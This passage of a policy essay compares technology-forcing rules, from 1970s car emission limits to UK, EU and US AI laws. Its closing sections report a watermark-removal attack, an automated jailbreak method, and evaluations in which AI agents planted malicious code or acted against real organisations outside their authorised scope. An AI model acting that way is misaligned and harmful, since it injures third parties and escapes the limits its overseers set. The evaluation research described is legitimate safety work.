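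| 1978–1981 | Postponed limits take effect | Weakly negative |
| 1982–1985 | No new limits | None found |
| 1986–1989 | Stricter Californian law in 1988 | None found |
| 1990–1993 | 1990 amendments passed, limits due in 1994 | Positive |
| 1994–1998 | New limits take effect | None found |

The pattern is striking, but the cost figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Lee and colleagues assumed that equipment cost stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, and again from 1984 until the new limits of 1994, so it hardly varied within the two periods that gave positive results. Those results mainly reflect the rise in patenting soon after the 1970 Act and the high level of patenting around the time of the 1990 amendments. Over the whole period, emission patents also followed the total number of car patents (a correlation of 0.80) much more closely than they followed equipment cost (0.38).

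The cost of compliance is an awkward measure of how strict a rule is. Carrión-Flores and Innes (2007), in *Does Induced Innovation Create an Environmental Policy Multiplier?*, point out that successful invention makes compliance cheaper, so a strict rule that worked could look lax.

The patents are still useful evidence against the claim that rules freeze existing practice. Inventors became more active when Congress demanded something carmakers could not yet do. Carmakers averaged about 31 patents a year and their suppliers about 37. What companies put into production is stronger evidence. Catalysts were on most new American cars by 1975, and by 1989 the best scrubbers removed more sulphur dioxide than the 1979 rule demanded. Neither would have happened under a rule based on what most companies were already doing when the government wrote it.

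These cases show that enacted rules don't always cap effort. Standards based on the best available technology still can, and so can exemptions for existing products. Hart gives the example of a chemical company whose current product is exempt from a new safety regime. The company has little reason to develop a safer product that would have to go through it.

### Firms that stopped at the limit and firms that went past it

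Emission patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s, before the full limits took effect, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s. Carmakers met the postponed limits by 1981, and no government announced tighter ones until California did in 1988. This pattern is consistent with companies losing interest once they have complied and expect no further requirement.

But safety patents followed a similar curve, so the cause may not have been specific to emission limits. Lee and colleagues suspect that the Reagan administration's hostility to regulation reduced both kinds of invention. This is plausible because the government rescinded the airbag rule in 1981, the same year carmakers finished complying with the emission limits. Carmakers also faced strong foreign competition, which may have left less money for research. Lee and colleagues found that American firms applied for fewer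 safety patents when foreign carmakers had a larger share of the market, but found no such link for emission patents. The fall in patenting therefore only weakly supports the claim that firms stop at the required level. It also does not show that engineers stopped improving the equipment, since they can refine a catalyst without patenting anything.

Two other cases support the claim more directly. Popp found that many scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule removed exactly the required 90 percent. And according to research that Hart cites, American fuel economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used most of their engine improvements to make cars heavier and more powerful rather than to save fuel.

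Some companies have gone further than a rule required, for several reasons.

- They sell in more than one country. Multinational firms often design for the strictest market, expecting the others to catch up, so their products may exceed the limits in force elsewhere.
- They expect the rule to tighten. American makers of air conditioners and refrigerators planned to spend $5 billion over a decade on equipment without hydrofluorocarbons, a class of greenhouse gases, because they expected stricter limits.
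- They get something in return. Carmakers joined the voluntary programme of the late 1990s for the sake of stable rules, although its nitrogen oxide limit was 0.2 grams per mile and the federal one 0.4. Once a company had joined, the government could enforce the lower limit.
- They can sell the surplus, as Tesla did with its Californian credits and power companies did with sulphur dioxide permits.

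In nearly all these cases, the company was responding to another rule, a rule it expected, or a payment a government had created. Companies seem to stop when further effort no longer benefits them, which under a single fixed limit is usually when they meet that limit. A technology-forcing standard can set the cap on effort very high without removing it.

Carrión-Flores and Innes assume in their model that companies rarely cut emissions much further than the government requires, because doing so is expensive. Their results therefore cannot be used to test that assumption.

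### Reasons to act early and reasons to hold back

The claim about timing is that companies make more effort under the threat of a rule than under the rule itself. Economists have modelled several ways a threat could make a company act. In Segerson and Miceli's model (1998), a company agrees to cut pollution voluntarily because the legislature might otherwise force it to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) describe companies that cut pollution so that citizens will not find it worth lobbying for a law. In Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model (2000), a leading company chooses the quality of its product before the regulator acts, and so gets a weaker standard.

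A simple calculation shows how much effort such a threat can produce. Suppose a proposed law would cost a company 100 and has an even chance of passing. If voluntary measures were certain to prevent it, the company would be willing to spend up to:

0.5 × 100 = 50

A company that sees an even chance of a law costing it 100 would spend at most 50 to prevent it, half of what the law would require. But if the company fears a harsher law costing 300, an even chance would justify spending 150, which is more than the milder law that eventually passes would have required. The claim that threats produce more effort than laws therefore depends on companies expecting something considerably worse than they get. It also depends on how well the industry cooperates, because each company would prefer its rivals to pay for the voluntary measures that protect them all.

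*Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* models situations in which a government does best to make regulation likely but not certain. The threat is credible in those situations, and neither side gains by renegotiating it later.

The threat of a stricter standard can also discourage innovation. A company that shows a cleaner technology is possible gives the regulator a reason to require it, so the company may prefer to fail or to hide its success. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed the car limits as a game in which companies respond strategically to regulation. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes it as well known that companies have a reason to suppress innovation when the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance. They hope to get a weaker standard, and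 society is worse off.

The fear seems reasonable. Carrión-Flores and Innes studied 127 American manufacturing industries from 1989 to 2002, using patents to measure environmental invention and reported releases of toxic chemicals to measure how strict the rules were in practice. They found that invention led to lower emissions, and they interpret this as regulators tightening standards once compliance became cheaper. But emissions could also fall because companies adopted better equipment voluntarily. Their interpretation assumes that companies do little more than the rules require.

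A company gains less by holding back when others could succeed. A monopolist can keep a discovery from the regulator by not making it, but a company with several competitors can't, because one of them could make it instead. Such a company may even want a tighter standard if it can meet the standard more cheaply than its competitors. Suppliers gain from a stricter rule, which may be one reason they applied for more emission patents than the carmakers did.

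The form of the rule matters too. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* compares emission standards with pollution taxes for a single polluting company. Compared with committing to a level in advance, letting the regulator adjust policy afterwards leads the company to innovate less under a standard and more under a tax.

In 1970, Congress reduced carmakers' incentive to hold back by writing the 90 percent emissions cut into the statute. A carmaker's progress could not lead to a stricter standard unless Congress passed another law. But progress did weaken the case for a one-year suspension, so carmakers still had some reason to appear unready.

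Innes (2006) argues that, to encourage research, a government may do best to commit to a standard stricter than it would choose once the research was finished. But once the research is finished, the government will want to relax the standard, and companies can foresee this. According to *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995), a regulator that has to update its standards as technology improves can instead use the delay before each update to influence the supply of clean technology.

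### How likely must enforcement be?

Whether a company tries to meet a demanding standard depends heavily on whether it believes the government will enforce it. Suppose research costs 60 and has a 0.6 chance of success. A company that misses the standard pays a penalty of 200 if the government enforces the rule, which happens with probability q. The company's expected costs are then:

without research: 200q

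with research: 60 + 0.4 × 200q

Research reduces the expected penalty by 0.6 × q × 200, so it is worthwhile only if that amount is greater than 60:

0.6 × q × 200 > 60, so q > 0.5

The company should invest only if it thinks enforcement is more likely than not. Even though the technology is promising and the penalty is more than three times the cost of the research, a company that expects the government to relent will not invest.

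The chance of enforcement also depends on the other companies. If every company fails, the government has to choose between punishing a whole industry and postponing the rule, and it will probably postpone. If one company succeeds, the others can no longer say that the standard is impossible. Suppose q is 0.2 when everyone fails and 0.9 when at least one competitor or supplier has succeeded. A company with one competitor would then face these choices:

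| What others are doing | Chance of enforcement if the company fails | Value of doing the research | Worth 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor does no research | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 200 = 24 | No |
| The competitor tries, with a 0.6 chance of success | 0.62 | 0.6 × 0.62 × 200 = 74.4 | Yes |
| A competitor or supplier has already succeeded | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 200 = 108 | Yes |

The figure in the middle row is a weighted average:

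0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Each company therefore does the research only if it expects the other to, so the same law could lead both to do it or neither. The companies would prefer that neither did, since each would then expect to pay only 0.2 × 200 = 40 in penalties. If both do the research, each expects to pay 60 for it and 0.4 × 0.62 × 200 = 49.6 in penalties, about 110 in total.

This gives companies a strong reason to coordinate on failure and makes an outside supplier important. If a supplier has a 50% chance of success, q rises to 0.55 even when the competitor does nothing, and research is then worth 66. If the supplier succeeds first, the company may simply buy the device, which also serves the standard's purpose.

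According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the consent decree that settled the antitrust case against the carmakers forbade them from sharing research on emission controls. This made it harder for them to coordinate, but it also meant that nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. To find out, the EPA made its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. The hearings gave the agency evidence to judge claims that the standards were impossible to meet, and they let each company see how close its rivals were to meeting them.

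The calculation has limits. GM's progress by April 1973 did little to make enforcement against Chrysler more likely, because the penalty might have put Chrysler out of business. A company that leads also risks spending money to meet a standard that the government then abandons, as the D.C. Circuit had feared would happen to Ford.

Making the penalty larger may not help, because q can fall faster than the penalty rises. A penalty of 1,000 with a 5 percent chance of enforcement makes the research worth only:

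0.6 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 30

A penalty of 150 with a 90 percent chance of being imposed makes research worth 81, which is enough. This supports penalties that a government would be willing to impose, such as California's fine for each missing electric car, as long as they are high enough to make research cheaper than paying. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review by the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly concludes that environmental policy in general has to be consistent and credible, so that companies can weigh the cost of doing nothing against the benefits of innovating.

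### Why an enacted standard can work like a threat

Much of the uncertainty remains after a technology-forcing standard is enacted, but the claim about timing assumes that enactment ends it. Carmakers knew the 1975 limits from the end of 1970, but they did not know whether the EPA would postpone them, whether Congress would step in, or what limits would come next. They could still try to influence these decisions by making progress or by arguing that they could not make any.

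The timing of the patents fits this. Lee and colleagues report that the year effects for emission patents rose until 1976 or 1977, fell as carmakers approached the limits of 1980 and 1981, and rose again until 1992 or 1993, just before the limits of 1994. Much of the invention therefore took place after Congress passed a law but before its full limits took effect. If enactment had removed the main reason for effort, patenting should have fallen when the laws passed.

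An enacted standard is therefore itself a threat when its deadline is in the future, its enforcement is doubtful and it may later be tightened. It can keep companies working as long as they believe that something worse will happen if they stop. It loses this effect when they have complied and expect no further tightening, or when they conclude that the government will give in. California may have encouraged that conclusion by repeatedly revising its electric car targets.

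Enactment still matters because companies can defeat a bill by delaying it, whereas an enacted standard takes effect unless they persuade a regulator, a court or a legislature to change it. They often succeeded, as with airbags, but it took work and they could not count on it.

The threat of a law may still prompt effort before enactment, since scrubber patents rose twice when Congress had only debated stricter limits. But the car patents are little help in comparing effort before and after enactment, because Lee and colleagues' data begin in 1968, less than three years before the 1970 Act, and California had already been regulating car emissions for several years. A good test would follow the same companies before and after enactment and measure how strict a law they expected at each point. None of the cases provides that, so the claim that threats draw more effort than rules remains unproven.

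### The Porter hypothesis

The Porter hypothesis, Michael Porter's argument that regulation can help companies, contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that some environmental rules stimulate innovation. The second, stronger claim is that this innovation can save companies so much money that they end up better off than without the rule. Only the first claim matters for whether rules cap effort, because a standard can force a great deal of invention and still leave the industry poorer.

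The evidence for the narrower claim is fairly good. Carrión-Flores and Innes found that stricter policy led to more environmental patents across the 127 industries they studied. They also found that this invention led to further cuts in pollution, beyond those from the original tightening, but that this effect, which they call the environmental policy multiplier, was small. That is a reason not to expect a strict rule to set off a long chain of improvements on its own.

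Some of the response to a rule comes from companies that it does not cover. ITIF reports that counting only the direct effect on regulated companies can underestimate total innovation by 71 percent. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), however, compares companies regulated under the European carbon market with others, which is possible because the market covered only installations that met certain criteria. Low-carbon innovation rose by as much as 10 percent among regulated companies, without reducing their patents on other technologies, but it did not rise among companies outside the market. The rise amounted to nearly 1 percent of European low-carbon patenting. A carbon market prices emissions and does not demand a particular breakthrough, so a technology-forcing standard might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if companies think they cannot meet it.

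There is less evidence for the stronger claim. Hart cites a large 2018 review by Cohen and Tubb that found "considerable heterogeneity" in the results of earlier studies. Hart adds that researchers who follow managers' decisions over several years often do find savings, though these may not cover the full cost of the rule. There are also individual successes. Lee and colleagues recount that when the American government banned chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans, companies developed new pump sprays that were cheaper than the products they replaced.

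Popp (2019) notes that forecasts of the cost of new environmental rules are often too high, and attributes this to innovation. Part of the gap may also come from companies exaggerating costs while lobbying against a rule. Even when a rule costs less than expected, it may not make anyone richer.

Porter also expected strict national rules to give domestic companies an advantage over foreign ones. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, report that the American car limits made domestic companies more innovative than foreign rivals, but only in the early years of regulation. In their 2007 companion paper, this result depended on six large American companies (GM, Ford and four suppliers). It weakened when they accounted for foreign patents, and disappeared when they used a three-year average of equipment cost. Foreign carmakers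 that sold cars in the United States had to meet the same limits, so the comparison does not show what American companies would have done without the limits.

### Which cases people remember

Well-known examples are a poor guide to how often technology-forcing standards succeed. Lee and colleagues write that such rules are generally known to be successful, citing scrubbers, the catalytic converter and the replacements for chlorofluorocarbons. All three did succeed, but the list leaves out cellulosic biofuel, for which Congress had just set much higher targets, and California's original electric car targets, which the state had already abandoned.

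Published histories can overstate how often such standards succeed. Suppose governments adopt 20 standards and 5 succeed, a rate of 25 percent. If historians write about 4 of the successes and 3 of the 15 failures, then 4 of the 7 published histories, or 57 percent, describe a success. The bias could also run the other way, because an expensive failure attracts attention and a standard that companies meet quietly may not.

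Governments also tend to use these standards when a technology already looks promising, as catalysts did from their use in the chemical industry and electric cars did after GM showed its prototype. Some of the inventions would probably have arrived later without a rule. A high success rate might therefore reflect a good choice of technology as much as the law's effect, and governments could not use it to predict results in a field where nobody has a promising prototype.

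Studies that cover many industries avoid the problem of famous cases, because researchers include industries whether or not anything memorable happened in them. But most of the rules in such studies do not force technology. The small multiplier that Carrión-Flores and Innes found is an average over mostly ordinary regulation, so we can't tell from it whether a few very demanding standards had large effects or failed.

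## What digital and AI laws require beyond current capability

The main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to publish and follow safety plans, test their models and report serious incidents. They do not set a level of safety that developers cannot yet reach. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, an older kind of digital law, comes closer to technology forcing. Under section 121, a regulator can order a company to try to develop software that finds child sexual abuse material, even if no existing software is good enough.

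The table sorts the main provisions into three classes. Disclosure or process duties require a company to write, check or report something. State-of-the-art duties require it to use the best existing methods. Duties beyond current capability require a result that nobody can yet achieve.

| Provision | What it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, section 121, order to use technology | Use detection software that has passed an accuracy assessment | Current state of the art |
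| UK Online Safety Act, section 121, order to develop technology | "Best endeavours" to develop or find software that meets the accuracy standards | Potentially beyond current capability, but only a duty to try |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark AI-generated content as robustly as is technically feasible | Current state of the art |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models by state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Current state of the art for testing, mainly process for the rest |
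| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow the developer's own safety framework, report incidents | Disclosure or process |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Disclosure or process |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Be able to shut down every copy of a model that the developer controls | Within current capability for today's models |

### Section 121 and the duty to try

Section 121 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, give two kinds of order to companies that run social media, messaging or search services. Ofcom calls both Technology Notices. One kind requires a company to use accredited technology, meaning a product that Ofcom or a body it appoints has approved as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. The other requires the company to use its "best endeavours to develop or source technology" that meets those standards. Ofcom can give the second kind only for child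 sexual abuse and exploitation, but such an order can cover private messages as well as public posts.

An order to develop technology is much like the standards in earlier sections. It names a purpose, the software has to meet an accuracy standard, and Ofcom sets a deadline for each step. The company can also buy the technology from a supplier, as carmakers did with catalysts.

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, a carmaker could not sell a car that missed the limits, however hard its engineers had tried. But a messaging company that makes every serious effort to develop the software complies with section 121 even if it ends up with nothing that works. Each Ofcom order also applies to only one company, so that company's competitors have no duty to look for the technology unless they receive their own orders.

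Ofcom has to complete several steps before it gives an order:

1. It obtains a report from an independent expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person".
2. It sends the company a warning notice that lists the steps it has in mind and a period for each.
3. It gives the company time to respond.
4. It decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate, considering such things as how much illegal content the service carries and how serious the harm is.

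When Ofcom sets the deadlines, it must consider the company's size and how far the technology has developed. The company can appeal, and Ofcom can change or withdraw the order. The timetable is therefore far more flexible than the one Congress wrote for cars.

Ofcom must consider fewer factors before ordering a company to develop technology than before ordering it to use technology. Before requiring a company to use a product, Ofcom must weigh the effect on freedom of expression, the risk of breaching privacy law, the effect on journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work. The Act does not require Ofcom to weigh these four factors when it orders a company to develop something, probably because nobody can judge how intrusive a product is before it exists. Human rights law would still require Ofcom to respect the rights to privacy and free expression.

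Ofcom would have to consider those four questions again if it later ordered the company to use what it had developed. It could then conclude that the software was too intrusive to require, after the company had paid to create it. A company that foresees this has less reason to put its best engineers on the work, and it already has the usual incentive to hide progress from a regulator.

The Act does not require Ofcom to consider whether an order is technically feasible. Parliament left feasibility out, as Congress did in 1970. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), which advises the government on the accuracy standards, acknowledges that suitable technology "may not currently exist", though Ofcom did not think it needed to decide at that stage whether it does. But the legal annex notes that Ofcom has promised in its guidance to consider feasibility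 for the company anyway.

### The dispute over encrypted messages

The hardest case for section 121 is end-to-end encryption, which apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use. The sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message cannot read it, and detection software on the company's servers could not either.

One proposed answer is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone or computer checks an image before the app encrypts it. Supporters argue that this is the only way to find abuse material on encrypted services. Security researchers and privacy campaigners reply that encryption offers little protection if software has already inspected the message. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after heavy criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety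 rules*).

X, the social media company, told Ofcom that scanning for specific content "cannot be achieved without compromising end-to-end encryption". Another respondent cited a report from the EU's data protection supervisor that described reliable detection in encrypted messages as technically impossible without sacrificing privacy. A third wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any technology that would undermine encryption.

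Ofcom refused to rule out any type of technology, replying that Parliament had made the power broad and technology-neutral. It said it would assess a product's accuracy first and its effect on a particular service later. This leaves the legal question open but does not answer the technical objection. If X is right, the two demands conflict, and more research cannot produce software that meets both. The carmakers of 1970 faced a hard engineering problem, but nobody showed that a clean exhaust was impossible in principle. Whether section 121 could force useful technology for encrypted services depends mostly on whether scanning on the phone counts as breaking the encryption. People disagree about that as much on principle as on engineering.

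Accuracy is a separate difficulty, and it affects unencrypted services too. Most of what people send is innocent, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service carries 100 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal, and its software finds 90 percent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

correct flags = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false flags = 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

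Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged images would be illegal. The Act allows a company under an order to use accredited technology to have human moderators sort the flagged images, but on a private messaging service, strangers would then see a great many innocent pictures.

Hash matching avoids much of this problem. It compares a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known illegal images, and large platforms already use it widely. But it cannot recognise new material, and respondents told Ofcom that some databases contain errors. They also said that developers struggle to get examples of illegal content to train new tools on, and that live video is hard to analyse as it happens.

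Ofcom advised the government to rely on an audit of the evidence a developer supplies about its product, including the product's false alarm rate. It decided against recommending independent tests of competing products on the same data. An audit can cover how a product performs over time and on different devices, which a single test might miss. But it gives engineers a less definite target than the car emissions limit of 0.41 grams per mile did, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how close anyone was to meeting it.

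### Ofcom's powers in November 2026

Ofcom could not use section 121 for nearly three years after the Act passed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), Ofcom told Parliament in its report for 2025 that it had issued no Technology Notices, because the government had not yet approved any accuracy standards. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026. Martin reports that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited products.

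On 16 November Ofcom announced new child-safety rules under other parts of the Act. They will take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, acknowledged that industry had made progress but told reporters that "we are not satisfied that enough is being done", according to Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026).

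Ofcom's rules go further than before but, like other feasibility-based standards, require only what existing tools can do. More services, including pornography sites, will have to use hash matching, which finds copies of catalogued images. Large platforms will also have to look for uncatalogued abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that find child abuse images. However, it did not accept high cost or the need to redesign a service as a sufficient excuse on its own.

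Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering whether to direct certain services to deploy specific technologies it considers effective. Ofcom plans to consult on this in 2027. Such rules would be design standards that spread proven tools to companies that don't yet use them.

Ofcom also announced in November that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, so it could not require phones to scan for abuse images. It left client-side scanning to section 121. The two positions may be compatible, since an order to a messaging company could apply to its app without regulating the phone. Ofcom has not issued an order that would test this reading.

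### Marking AI-generated content in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, companies may take account of cost, the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

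Companies have two main ways to mark an image. They can attach a label to the file's metadata, the hidden information that travels with it, but a screenshot removes this. Or they can add a watermark, a pattern of changes too small for people to see but detectable by software. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking, published in December 2025, called for companies to combine several techniques because none was good enough alone.

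Watermarks survive ordinary copying and compression better than they survive a deliberate attack. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes software that disrupts the patterns in which robust image watermarks must be embedded. The attacker needs neither access to the detector nor knowledge of which watermark the company used. Against the most resistant type tested, the attack cut the detection rate to at most 43 percent. The result concerns images and particular schemes, so it does not prove that every possible watermark will fail, but it makes it unlikely that companies could promise a mark that a determined person cannot remove.

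A law that simply required marks to survive such attacks would be technology-forcing. Article 50(2) is not, because a company whose watermark fails can answer that nobody had a feasible alternative. The duty may become stricter as methods improve, even if the text does not change. But like other "state of the art" clauses, it does not push the leading company to go further.

### What frontier developers must do

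California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. The framework must cover subjects including the developer's capability thresholds, its security against model theft and its use of outside assessors, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

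Because a developer must follow its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a broken promise. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, which disclosure alone would not do. But the penalty also makes ambitious promises riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises to solve a hard safety problem by next year could be penalised for missing the date, while a competitor that promised nothing could not. A developer can weaken its framework by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

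SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Regulators could learn from these reports which problems existing methods fail to prevent, but the reporting requirement does not oblige anyone to solve them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended Act relies instead on published safety frameworks and on incident reports within 72 hours. Even the original prohibition would not have set a measurable level of safety, because a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, probably by looking at what careful developers could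 do.

The European Union relies more on outside standards. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate is the most open-ended, and the Article does not specify how much risk may remain.

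A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers that sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk before they know whether a model meets them. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead with the model. This could create the same kind of pressure as a technology-forcing standard, by stopping a developer from releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe. But the developer writes the criteria, so the strength of that pressure depends largely on its choices and on how closely the EU's AI Office examines them.

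The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, ahead of ordinary best practice. A signatory may therefore have to adopt a method that a university or competitor has only recently demonstrated, but it does not have to achieve something that nobody has demonstrated.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would give the government a way to learn what models do, but the bill itself did not set a score that models had to reach.

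### The shutdown requirement in SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version, as long as the developer controlled them. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

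The shutdown clause was a performance standard. It did not refer to the developer's own framework, and the developer could not excuse a failure by showing that it had used the state of the art. In that respect, the clause was closer to the 1970 car limits than anything in SB 53 is.

For today's models, though, the clause probably required little that developers could not already do. A company can stop a model by cutting off the computers it runs on. The bill did not require the company to stop copies outside its control, such as those other people had downloaded, which would have been much harder.

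SB 1047's shutdown clause could have become technology-forcing later without amendment. If a future model could interfere with attempts to shut it down, its developer would have had to find a reliable way to do so before starting to train it. The requirement would have stayed the same but become harder to meet as models grew more capable, whereas the car emission limits became easier to meet as engineers improved the catalyst.

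## How an AI safety requirement could be written to force technology

A legislature could force progress on AI safety with a dated target or a gate. A dated target requires developers to reach a stated level of safety by a stated year and lets them keep selling what they have until then. A gate bars a developer from training or releasing a model until the developer has shown that the model meets the standard, however long that takes. Many countries regulate new medicines this way.

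The 1970 car limits combined the two forms, since carmakers had until model year 1975 to meet them and could not sell a model without a certificate. The main difference between the forms is whom delay hurts. A carmaker that made slow progress before 1975 lost no sales, while the public kept breathing smog. Under a gate, a developer earns nothing from its new model until it solves the problem, and the first company to solve it has the market for such models to itself for a while. Under the car limits, the D.C. Circuit feared the leading company would suffer for going first.

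A gate applies only to new models, however. A developer can keep selling an old model that would fail the test, or avoid the test by calling a new model an update. A dated target can cover every model on sale when the date arrives.

### Who proposes gates, and who prefers incentives

Several of the best-known proposals for strict AI rules are gates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes red lines, a short list of things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show before release that their systems will not cross these lines. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would put the gate before development. It calls for a ban on building AI far more capable than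 people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, so a test result alone could not lift the ban.

OpenAI published a paper in September 2026 on making a safety case before large training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case can draw on many kinds of evidence, which suits a field without a settled test, but how demanding it is depends on who judges it. Also in September 2026, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do.

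OpenAI has also imposed gates on itself. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. The company suspended internal access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August, OpenAI reported that many workloads would stay paused until its engineers had moved them to more secure systems. It also held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

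These pauses made engineers do work the company might otherwise have put off, and a legal gate would have the same purpose. But OpenAI chose what evidence it needed and decided when it had enough, and a company with a rival close behind might decide sooner that its evidence was sufficient.

Other people would rather reward safety than require it. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, an advantage in government contracts, tax reductions for customers who buy certified systems, and a presidential medal. He bases these on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, and the credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same incentive, and mentions that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing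 power and gave it 1 or 2 percent.

Arbel's case for starting with incentives is partly political, because the federal government has been hostile to mandates. He also argues that legislators would not know what to require, since "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," and that incentives could produce the methods that a later mandate would spread. The history of scrubbers partly supports him, since the EPA paid for the test plants that helped make them reliable. But the agency had already set a limit that gave power companies a reason to buy scrubbers. Without a mandate, a company could ignore a tax credit. The credit also rewards spending rather than results, and Arbel concedes that auditors would struggle to tell safety research from general product improvement.

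### Which safety properties can be measured

Either form of rule needs something that outsiders can measure. In 1970 people disagreed about how to remove carbon monoxide from car exhaust, but they agreed on what a gram of it was. AI researchers have no comparable measure for most of what they mean by safety.

Resistance to expert misuse is fairly easy to measure. An evaluator can pay specialists to spend a fixed number of hours trying to get dangerous help from a model, and record how many succeed. But the result soon goes out of date because attackers find better methods, a problem carmakers did not face when they had to cut carbon monoxide emissions. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended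 systems. A limit based on how long human experts need would mean much less once attackers had such a tool.

The rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also be measured. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the model that OpenAI released that September. They placed it in simulated cybersecurity contests, told it which networks it could attack, and made internet access appear to be switched on. In the scenario, earlier attempts at the contest had failed. They counted how often the model attacked an outsider instead, by trying to plant malicious code in open-source software that the target used. Another AI model simulated every website and computer, so the attacks could not reach real systems.

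The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts around Astra to block cyberattacks, so the figures describe the model rather than the product customers use.

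The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had drawn the most attacks in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49. A similar gap in the instructions may have contributed to a real incident that July, when AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks with a live internet connection. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

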